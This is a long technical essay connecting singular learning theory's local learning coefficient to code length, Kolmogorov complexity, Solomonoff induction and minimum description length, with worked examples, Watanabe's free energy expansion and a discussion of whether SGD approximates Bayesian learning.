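# The local learning coefficient read as a description length

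## Code lengths, Kolmogorov complexity and redundant parameters

Singular learning theory studies statistical models whose parameters are partly redundant, so that many different settings produce the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, and neural networks are the best-known models of this kind. Its central number, the learning coefficient λ, measures how fast the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed error goes to zero. The coefficient also appears in Bayesian statistics, where the free energy (minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to n data points) contains a term λ log n, as *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) sets out.

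Information theory measures the complexity of an object by counting the bits in its shortest description. Researchers often move between this measure and λ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, treats a local form of λ as a measure of a network's effective complexity, and the papers that introduced this local form motivate it by counting bits. Whether this step is legitimate depends on how code length and λ are defined.

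### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of zeros and ones to each possible message. If messages follow one another without commas, the receiver must be able to tell where each codeword ends. The simplest way to guarantee this is to use a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the example a = 0, b = 10, c = 11. If c were 01 instead, the codeword for a would be the beginning of the codeword for c, and the string 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

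Short codewords are scarce, and one can say exactly how scarce. Read each codeword as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The codeword 0 then claims every fraction that starts 0.0, which is half of the interval, and the codeword 10 claims a quarter. In general a codeword of length ℓ claims a stretch of length 2^(−ℓ), and in a prefix code no two stretches overlap. The lengths must therefore satisfy

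Σ 2^(−ℓ(x)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all messages x. This is Kraft's inequality. It holds in the other direction too: a prefix code with given lengths exists if and only if the lengths obey the inequality, as *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states it.

Codes and probability distributions are interchangeable because probabilities also add up to one. Given a distribution p, the lengths −log₂ p(x), rounded up, obey Kraft's inequality, so a prefix code with those lengths exists. For example, an outcome of probability 1/8 gets a three-bit codeword. Conversely, a prefix code with lengths ℓ(x) defines a distribution p(x) = 2^(−ℓ(x)), possibly with some probability left over. Rounding adds at most one bit to a whole message, however long, if the sender encodes the message as a unit, so theorists ignore it and call −log p(x) itself the code length. The length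 is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural; one nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

Language models are trained to minimize code length. The usual loss for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that these losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. A model with an average loss of 2 nats per token on a text could therefore compress that text to about 2.9 bits per token.

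No code can shorten every string. At most a fraction 2^(−k) of all strings of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits, so fewer than one in a million coin-toss sequences will compress by more than 20 bits. The sender must choose which strings get short codewords before seeing the data, and benefits only if the data turn out to be one of those strings.

### Two-part codes

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned this into a method of statistical inference, the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest total code for model and data together. The oldest version uses a two-part code. The sender first transmits a hypothesis H, using L(H) bits, and then the data D encoded with the help of H, using L(D|H) bits. Suppose the hypotheses are polynomials. A polynomial of high degree with finely specified coefficients takes many bits to state and leaves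 small errors to encode, whereas a straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors. The total length is smallest somewhere in between.

A probabilistic hypothesis fixes the length of the second part of the code, L(D|H) = −log p(D|H), but not the length of the first part, which encodes the hypothesis itself. Any particular hypothesis can have a short codeword under one code and a very long one under another, and Grünwald warns that the procedure becomes arbitrary without some further principle. Rissanen first proposed choosing the code for hypotheses with the best worst case over all data. In 1985, Andrew Barron proposed encoding a hypothesis by the shortest computer program that calculates its probabilities. From 1984 onwards, Rissanen moved to one-part codes, which never state a hypothesis. One can grade any of these codes by its redundancy, the length it uses beyond what a sender who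 knew the true distribution of the data would need.

When several hypotheses in a code stand for the same function, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) takes the function's description length to be that of its shortest hypothesis. This can be longer than necessary. Suppose that 1,024 settings of a network's weights all compute the same function and that each has a 50-bit codeword. Their combined probability under the code is 2¹⁰ × 2^(−50) = 2^(−40), so a code that only had to identify the function could give it a 40-bit codeword. The other ten bits specify which of the equivalent settings was chosen. For continuous parameters, the corresponding saving depends on volume, which is why λ affects the description length.

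### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The choice of code looks less arbitrary if any computer program may serve as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts on a fixed universal machine. A universal machine is one that can simulate every other. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proposed the idea independently in the 1960s. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so K is a code length in Kraft's sense. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the standard examples in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. A run of 10,000 ones has a program of about log 10,000 bits, plus a fixed overhead for the loop. The first n bits of π need on the order of log n bits, almost all of them to state n. A record of n fair coin tosses nearly always needs about n bits.

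K seems to depend on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every string x.

The proof uses an interpreter. A Java interpreter written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program that prints x, is a LISP program that prints x, so the complexity of x in LISP exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the length of the interpreter. Exchanging the two languages gives the opposite bound. The constant does not depend on x and hardly matters for long strings, but it can be larger than the complexity of a short string. The theory is therefore about how K grows, and Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that a statement of the form "K(a) = b" about one string means little.

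No program can compute K for every input. If one could, a second program of some fixed length c could take a number b as input, search for the first integer of complexity at least b, and print it. But that program and its input together are only about 2 log b + c bits long, which is less than b when b is large, so the integer would have complexity less than b, a contradiction. One can find shorter and shorter programs for x, as a compressor such as gzip does crudely, but never be sure that the last one is the shortest.

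Solomonoff wanted a probability distribution for prediction, and obtained one from the same machinery. Let a universal machine read fair coin flips as its program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|r|),

where the sum runs over the programs r that print x, and |r| is the length of r. Every program counts, with exponentially less weight for longer ones. One might expect the crowd of long programs to matter a good deal. For the closely related prior on outputs after which the machine halts it does not: the *Lecture notes* prove that minus the logarithm of this prior equals K(x) up to a constant, so all the other programs together raise the weight of the shortest by no more than a constant factor.

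Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with such a prior, and its guarantee depends on the prior weights. A mixture that gives predictor i the initial weight w(i) always assigns the data at least w(i) times the probability that predictor i assigns. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log w(i) on any sequence. If the weight is 2 to the minus the length of the predictor's program, the excess is at most that length in bits, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg accepts this theorem but denies that the method is universal. A mixture over all computable predictors is not itself computable, and Hilary Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can calculate its forecast at each step and choose as the next bit one to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting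 sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

### Charging for time

K and M take no account of how long a program runs. A ten-line program that needs longer than the age of the universe counts as a ten-line program. Leonid Levin's complexity Kt adds a charge for time:

Kt(x) = min over programs r of { |r| + log₂ t(r, x) },

where t(r, x) is the number of steps in which r produces x. A doubling of the running time costs one bit. A program of 100 bits that runs for 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, scores 130; a program of 120 bits that does the same job in 32 steps scores 125 and wins, although K prefers the first.

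Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, made the corresponding change to Solomonoff's prior, on the ground that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His construction runs all programs in phases. In phase i each program r of length up to i gets 2^(i−|r|) steps, so that r prints x in phase i exactly when |r| + log₂ t(r, x) ≤ i. The speed prior of x adds up 2^(−i) × 2^(−|r|) over all phases i and all programs r that print x in that phase. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that up to a constant factor this equals

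Σ 2^(−2|r|) / t(r, x).

A program's length enters the speed prior twice, through the phase and through the explicit weight. The prior therefore ranks the two programs in the example just given as K does, with weight 2^(−230) for the slow program and 2^(−245) for the fast one. Filan and colleagues propose a variant with weight 2^(−|r|) / t(r, x), which ranks programs as Kt does. Under both priors, the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t.

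### Regular and singular models

An exact setting of a statistical model's continuous parameters has no finite code, because a real number has infinitely many digits. One can instead encode a region of settings that are good enough, and the length of the code depends on the size of the region.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in dividing models into regular and singular ones. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere; otherwise it is singular. The matrix measures how strongly the predicted distribution responds to small parameter changes, and invertibility means that it responds to changes in every direction. Neural networks are singular for several reasons. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without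 effect, and swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the function unchanged. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classical results on MDL assume regular models, so they do not apply directly to neural networks.

Let w₀ be a parameter at which the expected loss is lowest, and let the excess loss G(w) be the expected loss at w minus that at w₀. Write V(ε) for the volume of the set of parameters with G(w) ≤ ε. Under mild conditions, the chief of which is that G is an analytic function, the volume obeys a simple law as the tolerance ε goes to zero:

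V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, m ≥ 1 is its multiplicity, a whole number, and c is a positive constant. A small λ means that the good region shrinks slowly as the tolerance ε decreases. In a regular model with d parameters, G is a quadratic bowl near w₀, and the good region is an ellipsoid whose d axes all shrink like √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1.

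Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities implies that λ exists for singular models and is rational. By this theorem, we can change coordinates, piece by piece, until G becomes a product of powers, u₁^(k₁) u₂^(k₂) ⋯, times a positive factor that doesn't affect λ. The change of coordinates distorts volume, and the distortion is also a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) ⋯. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum at the same place. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) defines λ this way.

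### Three cases with two parameters

Let w₁ and w₂ each range from −1 to 1, so that together they cover a square of area 4. Up to a constant factor, each excess loss below comes from a small regression problem with Gaussian noise in which the correct prediction is always zero.

The first example is G = w₁² + w₂², which arises when the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The good region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. This is the regular case, in which λ is half the number of parameters. The rule for exponents gives the same λ. Substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns G into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies the area element by u, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

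If the model predicts w₁x and ignores w₂, then G = w₁². The good region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, so its area is 4√ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The unused parameter w₂ contributes nothing to the exponent.

In the last case the model multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, like a network with two layers of one unit each, and G = w₁²w₂². G is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other, so the perfect settings form a cross. The good region consists of the points with |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε, and integrating gives its area as 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The leading term is 2√ε ln(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 as for the strip, but now m = 2. The logarithm comes from the four corners of the cross, where the region extends into the space between the arms. Each time w₁ halves, from 1 down to √ε, the permitted range of w₂ doubles, so each halving contributes the same area, and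 the number of halvings grows like log(1/ε).

To turn areas into bits, Lau and colleagues take minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the space that the good region fills. For the three cases the cost comes to:

| Excess loss G | Area V(ε) | λ | m | Bits at ε = 2⁻²⁰ | Bits at ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 20.3 | 40.3 |
| w₁² | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
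| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε (1 + ½ ln 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 7.0 | 16.1 |

Halving the tolerance ε twenty times adds 20 bits to the code length in the bowl and 10 in the strip. It adds 9.1 in the cross, because the logarithmic factor still slightly reduces the number of bits each halving adds. This reduction fades as ε shrinks.

Lines of perfect settings can cross without producing a logarithm. *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds* (2024) treats products of linear factors, one for each of several lines through a point. For the four lines of w₁³w₂ − w₁w₂³, the area where the product's absolute value is below ε shrinks like ε^(1/2), with multiplicity 1. An excess loss equal to the square of that product would have λ = 1/4 and no logarithm. With that many lines, the crossing point has its own exponent, which is lower than that of any single line.

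The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent found by measuring volume only in a small ball around one parameter, such as the weights at which training stopped. The reference point w₀ then only needs to be a local minimum of the expected loss. Lau and colleagues illustrate a degenerate minimum with G = w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ = 1/4 at the origin. At w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1/2, on the same line of perfect settings, the factor w₂⁴ is nearly constant nearby, so the local exponent is 1/2 even though both settings predict equally well. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) states that the global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones over all optimal parameters, since the region that shrinks most slowly ends up with nearly all the volume.

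### An exponent and a count of bits

The logarithm of the volume law puts the two notions side by side. The number of bits needed to single out the good region is

λ log₂(1/ε) − (m − 1) log₂ log(1/ε) + a constant.

In this formula, λ is a rate, which Lau and colleagues describe informally as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. The total number of bits at a given tolerance also depends on the number of halvings and on the constant. For example, multiplying the bowl's excess loss by 2²⁰ makes its walls about a million times steeper. The exponent is still 1, but specifying the good region takes 20 more bits at every small tolerance. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) distinguishes the rate from the total and estimates the volume around a trained network directly, whereas the LLC gives only the exponent.

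Kolmogorov complexity K also has an undetermined constant, but its leading term is the length of an actual program. The leading term here is λ times a logarithm whose argument depends on ε, which is not yet fixed. Reading the exponent λ as a description length therefore requires specifying what the code describes (the data, the weights or a program) and what sets ε.

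## How the free energy becomes a code length

If the code describes the data, Bayesian statistics supplies both the code and the tolerance. Suppose that a sender and a receiver share a model p(x|w), for instance a network architecture with adjustable weights w, and a prior density φ(w) over those weights. The sender wants to transmit n observations x₁, …, xₙ. Write L_n(w) for the average loss of setting w on them, that is, −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ|w). The free energy is

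F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

### The mixture code

exp(−n L_n(w)) is the probability that setting w gives to the whole data set. The integral averages this probability over the prior. The resulting Bayesian mixture of all the settings is itself a probability distribution, so it defines a code. Up to rounding, F_n is the length in nats of the data set under this code. If the observations are real numbers, the sender must first round them to a fixed precision, which adds practically the same length under every model.

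Suppose a coin lands heads with probability w, and w has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The mixture gives any particular sequence of n tosses with k heads the probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. For two heads followed by a tail this is 1/12, so encoding the sequence without sending a value of w takes F₃ = log 12, about 2.5 nats or 3.6 bits.

The same length comes out if the sender encodes one toss at a time. After k heads in n tosses, the mixture predicts heads with probability (k+1)/(n+2), a rule that goes back to Laplace. The three tosses then have probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and their product is again 1/12. For any model, as with language models, the one-step-ahead prediction losses add up to the code length of the whole sequence:

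F_n = Σ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where each prediction averages the model over the posterior distribution given the earlier observations. The equality is exact for every data set. The receiver can decode the message because at each step it already holds the observations on which the next prediction depends. Codes of this sequential kind are called prequential. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), their advantage over two-part codes is that the sender need not encode a parameter, and so need not choose a precision for it.

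Watanabe (2022) points out in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that the expected test loss, which is the expected loss on observation n+1, equals the expected value of F_{n+1} minus that of F_n. The free energy also includes the losses on all earlier observations, so the model with the lowest free energy may not predict the next observation best.

### Watanabe's expansion

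A sender who knew the best parameter w₀ in advance would need n L_n(w₀) nats. Watanabe proved that the mixture needs

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here O_p(1) is a remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. If w₀ gives the true distribution, the terms after the first add up to the redundancy of the mixture code.

Watanabe (2012) sets out the theorem's conditions in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. The observations are independent draws from one distribution. The parameters fill a compact region with an analytic boundary, and the prior is a non-negative analytic function times a smooth positive one. All optimal parameters give the same distribution. For an optimal parameter w₀, the log ratio f(x, w) = log p(x|w₀)/p(x|w), whose mean is the excess loss G(w), is analytic in w. Near the optimal parameters, the mean square of f must be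 at most a constant times G(w), so a parameter that is almost as good as w₀ on average must also make almost the same predictions case by case.

A fair coin shows what goes wrong otherwise, if the model allows only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. The two settings have the same average loss, so the excess loss of one over the other is zero, but the mean square of f is not. In a million tosses, the number of heads typically differs from half a million by about 500. The log-likelihoods of the two settings then differ by about 400 nats, far more than log n = 13.8.

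The condition on f holds automatically if the true distribution belongs to the model or if the model is regular at the optimum. Otherwise it fails in general, and the free energy can then behave differently. Presumably neither case applies to a network trained on photographs or text, and Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

### Where the logarithm comes from

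The λ log n term follows from the volume law, V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), by a short argument. Take the factor exp(−n L_n(w₀)) out of the integral and ignore sampling noise. What remains is

∫ exp(−n G(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ e^(−t) V(t/n) dt,

where V now measures volume with the prior and t runs from zero to infinity. A parameter with excess loss 1/n costs one extra nat over the whole data set, so its weight in the integral is 1/e. With excess loss 10/n the weight is already down to about 1/22,000. Meanwhile the volume V(t/n) grows only about as fast as t^λ. The exponential wins, and nearly all of the integral comes from parameters whose excess loss is of order 1/n. The integral is therefore a constant times V(1/n), or

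constant × n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

and minus its logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant.

The argument also determines the tolerance ε, which the volume law alone does not. With n observations, ε is about 1/n, because the data hardly distinguish between parameters whose total losses differ by less than a nat.

A proof must also handle the noise. Watanabe writes n times the empirical excess loss as nG(w) minus √(nG(w)) times a random function of w. In the original coordinates, this function is 0/0, and so undefined, at the optimal parameters. Hironaka's change of coordinates turns G into a product of powers and makes the function well defined there, and the function converges to a Gaussian process. For parameters with nG(w) near 1, the noise is also of order 1, so it can change the remainder but not the coefficient of log n.

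### Bits per doubling

For the bowl, the strip and the cross, the three two-parameter cases of the previous section, the penalty λ log n − (m−1) log log n comes to:

| Excess loss G | λ | m | Nats at n = 10³ | Nats at n = 10⁶ | Bits added from n = 10⁶ to 2 × 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 1.00 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 0.50 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 0.43 |

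These figures leave out the constants, which would add between 0.1 and 0.7 nats at n = 10⁶ with a uniform prior and no sampling noise. In other models the constants can be far larger.

In bits, λ log n is λ log₂ n, so each doubling of the data adds about λ bits to the redundancy. In the strip, the second thousand observations together add about half a bit, and so do the second million. Watanabe shows that after n observations, a Bayesian learner's expected loss on the next one exceeds that of a learner that knows the best parameter by about λ/n nats. With λ = 1/2 and a million observations, the excess is about half a millionth of a nat. Summing λ/i over i from n to 2n gives about λ log 2 nats, or λ bits, which matches the redundancy added by doubling the data.

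The first term of the expansion, by contrast, grows in proportion to n. If each observation requires one nat even under the best parameter, a million observations require a million nats, and 13.8 nats is negligible in comparison. The penalty matters when the models or regions of parameter space being compared have nearly equal losses.

### The regular case

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1, and the expansion reduces to a result that is much older than singular learning theory. In 1978 Gideon Schwarz proposed the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model by

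n L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n,

where ŵ is the parameter with the lowest loss on the data. Regular models also permit a sharper statement. Around ŵ the integrand is close to a Gaussian bump, whose volume one can write down, and the result is

F_n = n L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det H(ŵ) − log φ(ŵ) + o(1).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its determinant measures how sharply the loss curves. For the coin, H is 1/(w(1−w)). After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the mixture code is 3.3 nats longer than a code that uses w = 0.7 from the start. Of these, 2.5 come from the term with n and 0.8 from the curvature. With 990 heads, the curvature term rises to 2.3 nats because predictions near w = 0.99 are more sensitive to small changes in w. The curvature term does not grow with n, so when n is large, the number of parameters affects the code length more than the curvature does.

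Rissanen derived (d/2) log n from coding theory. He proved in the 1980s that for regular models no code can have a smaller redundancy to leading order, except on a set of true parameters with zero volume. In 1990 Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron calculated the expected redundancy of the Bayesian mixture, including the constant terms from the curvature and the prior. Vijay Balasubramanian later treated these constant terms, like the parameter count, as part of a model's complexity.

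None of this carries over to singular models, because the determinant of H is zero at the optimum and its logarithm is minus infinity. One can repair the formula in mild cases such as the strip, which becomes regular once the unused parameter w₂ is dropped. But at the centre of the cross all the second derivatives are zero, so no choice of directions leaves a Gaussian bump. Lau and colleagues make this objection to earlier work that measured the flatness of a network's minimum by log det H.

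Counting parameters also gives absurd answers for large networks. Take a network with 100 million weights that sorts a million images into ten classes. The BIC penalty is about 690 million nats, yet a sender who had learned nothing at all could transmit the million labels with 2.3 million nats. (The formula assumes far more observations than parameters, so one should not expect it to work here.)

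In his 2012 paper, Watanabe writes that "neither AIC, BIC, nor MDL can be used" to evaluate singular models (AIC is another criterion that counts parameters). This is true of MDL if the term means the formula with d/2. The MDL principle still applies, because F_n is a code length whatever the shape of the posterior. Watanabe's early work called the free energy "stochastic complexity", which was Rissanen's term for the shortest length to which a class of models can compress the data. The term appears in the titles of papers that he and Keisuke Yamazaki published in 2003 and 2005, on mixture models and hidden Markov models among others.

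### From the posterior to a single network

A Bayesian learner averages over all parameters. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which produces a single parameter w* by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. The local learning coefficient (LLC) at w* depends on the shape of the expected loss around w*, not on how w* was found.

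The LLC also has a coding interpretation. We can restrict the prior to a small ball around w*, rescale it to integrate to one, and build the mixture code from it. If the same conditions hold within the ball, the code's length is n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n, plus the usual smaller terms. Lau and colleagues also need to assume that no equally good parameter in the ball is more degenerate than w*. The LLC is then about the number of bits, beyond n L_n(w*), that each doubling of the data adds for a Bayesian learner who already knows which neighbourhood to search.

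One can estimate this rate without computing the integral. Watanabe's 2012 method flattens the posterior by replacing exp(−n L_n(w)) with exp(−nβ L_n(w)), where β = 1/log n. Parameters drawn from it have an average total excess loss nG(w) of about λ/β = λ log n, so the average of n L_n(w) over the draws agrees with F_n up to and including the λ log n term. Lau and colleagues keep the sampler close to w* and solve for λ. They tested the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, because the exact coefficient is known for these networks. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, even when SGD found w*.

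The claim that learning selects parameters with short codes is a separate one, and it is correct for Bayesian learning. If we divide the parameter space into neighbourhoods and define a free energy F for each by integrating over it alone, the posterior probability of a neighbourhood is proportional to exp(−F). Suppose neighbourhood A has a loss lower by 0.001 nats per observation, while B has a λ lower by 10. To leading order, B is more probable as long as 10 log n exceeds 0.001n, which is up to about 117,000 observations. Beyond that, A is more probable. Bayesian learning therefore favours a shorter code over a slightly better fit until there are enough data for the difference in fit to outweigh the difference in code length.

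Nothing comparable is known for optimizers. Even an ideal optimizer, which always found the parameter with the lowest training loss, would behave differently from a Bayesian learner. Watanabe shows that the expected excess loss of this parameter is 1/(2n) times the average maximum of a squared random process over the set of optimal parameters. In a regular model this equals d/(2n), which is also λ/n. In a singular model the set of optimal parameters is larger, so the optimizer can fit more noise. Degeneracy therefore lowers the Bayesian learner's test loss but can raise the optimizer's.

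SGD is not an ideal optimizer either, and it may have its own bias towards degenerate solutions. Lau and colleagues suspect it does, but they note that the LLC's role in a learner's preferences has been proved only for Bayesian learning. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with a lower estimated LLC and a higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. This fits their suspicion, but it also shows that the LLC of the final network depends on optimizer settings that do not occur in the posterior. Nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18, so only the differences between runs are informative.

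### The parity objection

Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob discussed the gap between the two kinds of learning online, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* Bushnaq had circulated slides proposing that fitting a large network by local optimization roughly approximates Solomonoff induction, because simple functions correspond to exponentially more parameter settings, much as simple hypotheses correspond to more programs. Vaintrob replied, using parity as his main example, that training does not sample from this prior, and that what SGD can find matters even more than what the prior favours.

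In a parity problem, each input is a string of bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones within a secret subset of positions is odd or even. With 100 positions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, so 100 bits suffice to name the rule. A Bayesian learner with equal prior weight on all the subsets needs few examples. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong subsets, so after 110 examples the expected number of wrong ones left is about 1/1,000. Computing the right subset isn't hard, because the examples form a system of linear equations.

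Gradient descent fails because the gradient of the expected loss is nearly the same for almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible parity rules, so it gives almost no information about which rule is correct. Any two different rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their subsets differ in only one position, so a network that computes the rule for an almost correct subset does no better than chance. Vaintrob says that the most efficient solution is provably out of reach "in a certain sense". The qualification is needed because the known proofs assume some noise or rounding in the gradients.

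The free energy doesn't show whether SGD will find a solution. Suppose that a network can represent the correct rule by weights with λ = 1,000. Guessing takes log 2, or 0.69 nats, per example, so if we count only the leading terms, the correct solution has the shorter code from about 14,000 examples onwards. SGD would keep guessing, even though the correct solution has a well-defined coefficient and a Bayesian learner would find it.

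Vaintrob concludes more generally that networks do prefer efficient and degenerate solutions, but only among small modifications of what they have already learned, so a chain of learnable steps must lead from a generic starting point to the final algorithm. He adds that a network with some grasp of language and logic could solve parity by a more roundabout route, reaching a less degenerate solution with the same inputs and outputs. He even claims that the solution predicted by the true Bayesian prior is not learnable in any interesting real-world context. Parity does not support so strong a claim, because it is an extreme case in which partial knowledge of the rule does not reduce the loss. In most tasks that people train networks on, partial knowledge helps. The example does refute the general claim that gradient training finds the solution with the shortest code.

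Bushnaq agreed, and described the slides as a zeroth-order toy story that needed the accompanying talk. He also suggested comparing Solomonoff induction, Bayesian learning on a network and SGD on the same network, though he admitted that the first two can't be run for most realistic problems.

Hänni also doubts the Bayesian side of the comparison. He regards conditioning a network's prior on the data as a completely different learning algorithm from gradient descent, and says he lacks good evidence on whether it generalizes as well. He expects Bayesian learning of Boolean functions to reduce, in the limit of infinitely wide networks, to a form of polynomial fitting that generalizes poorly, though he warns that his calculations are loose. If he is right, SGD sometimes generalizes better than the Bayesian learning that is supposed to explain it.

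Later work in this line also assumes Bayesian learning. Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* (2025) connects singular learning theory with algorithmic information theory, the field of Kolmogorov complexity. It derives an upper bound on prediction error for Bayesian learning on neural networks, which holds even when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. The bound does not cover networks trained by SGD.

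## A two-part code for models with redundant parameters

Unlike the mixture code, a two-part code explicitly encodes a hypothesis. Rissanen's theory provides two-part codes for regular models, but Daniel Murfet warned in a 2024 online note that its assumptions fail for neural networks. He expected singular learning theory to yield a correct version of MDL, but wrote that until someone had worked it out, people should not presume a basic connection between what Bayesian learning on networks favours and any simple notion of description length.

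Murfet published such a version in October 2025 with Einar Urdshals, Edmund Lau, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, restate its main theorem: there is a two-part code whose redundancy is

R_n = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

for every true distribution q that the model can represent. Watanabe's expansion gives the mixture code the same leading terms. Both λ and m depend on q, but the code does not. The sender and the receiver fix it before they see the data, and they need to know neither q nor λ. They must, however, agree on n in advance, because the code depends on it.

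### The net and its codewords

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖p) is the average number of extra nats per observation that a sender uses by encoding data from q with a code meant for p. If the parameter w gives the distribution p_w and the model contains q, then the excess loss G(w) is D(q‖p_w).

Exact values of continuous parameters have no finite code, so the two parties choose a net. This is a finite list of distributions from the model such that every distribution in the model is within divergence ε of one on the list. Such a list exists for every positive ε because the parameter space W is compact.

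Next, each distribution p on the list needs a codeword. Let V_p(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters whose distributions lie within ε of p. Dividing by the total volume Vol(W) gives the probability that a parameter drawn uniformly at random lands in this set, and the codeword for p has length

log(Vol(W) / V_p(ε)).

Consider a model that predicts a·x from an input x, with Gaussian noise and a slope a between −1 and 1. Scale the input so that the excess loss is the squared error in the slope. (The theorem assumes finitely many possible observations, which this model violates, but the arithmetic of the net is the same.) At ε = 2⁻²⁰, a natural net consists of the multiples of 2⁻⁹, about a thousand slopes, each standing for all slopes within 2⁻¹⁰ of it. Three architectures can produce exactly this set of slopes: a single weight w, a product w₁w₂ of two weights, and the cube w³ of one weight.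 All weights range from −1 to 1. The codewords then have these lengths in bits:

| Slope a | a = w | a = w₁w₂ | a = w³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 1/2 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| 7/8 | 10.0 | 12.9 | 11.5 |

### Rounding the best fit

The sender finds the maximum-likelihood distribution p̂, the one in the model that gives the data the highest probability, and rounds it to the nearest net point p*. The message is the codeword for p* followed by the data encoded with p*. The sender could instead search the whole net for the point that gives the shortest message, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* defines the length of a two-part code as this minimum. Rounding gives an upper bound on the minimum and is easier to analyse.

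The second part of the message exceeds the ideal length by Σ log q(xᵢ)/p*(xᵢ), and the proof must show that this sum stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe had already proved that D(q‖p̂) is of order 1/n, and rounding p̂ to p* moves the hypothesis by a divergence of at most ε. Divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so we cannot simply add the two. But if every probability in the model is at least some η > 0, the divergence between two distributions is between 1/2 and 1/(2η) times their squared Euclidean distance, so D(q‖p*) is at most a constant times (D(q‖p̂) + ε).

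With ε = a/n for a constant a, D(q‖p*) is therefore of order 1/n, so encoding n observations with p* instead of q takes a bounded number of extra nats on average. The variance of log q(x)/p*(x) is also at most a constant times the divergence, so it is of order 1/n for one observation and of order 1 for the sum. Bernstein's inequality, a bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, then shows that large deviations from the average are improbable. The inequality applies to a fixed distribution, whereas p* depends on the data. The conclusion still holds if the net points are well spaced, because only a bounded number of them lie within a divergence of order 1/n from q.

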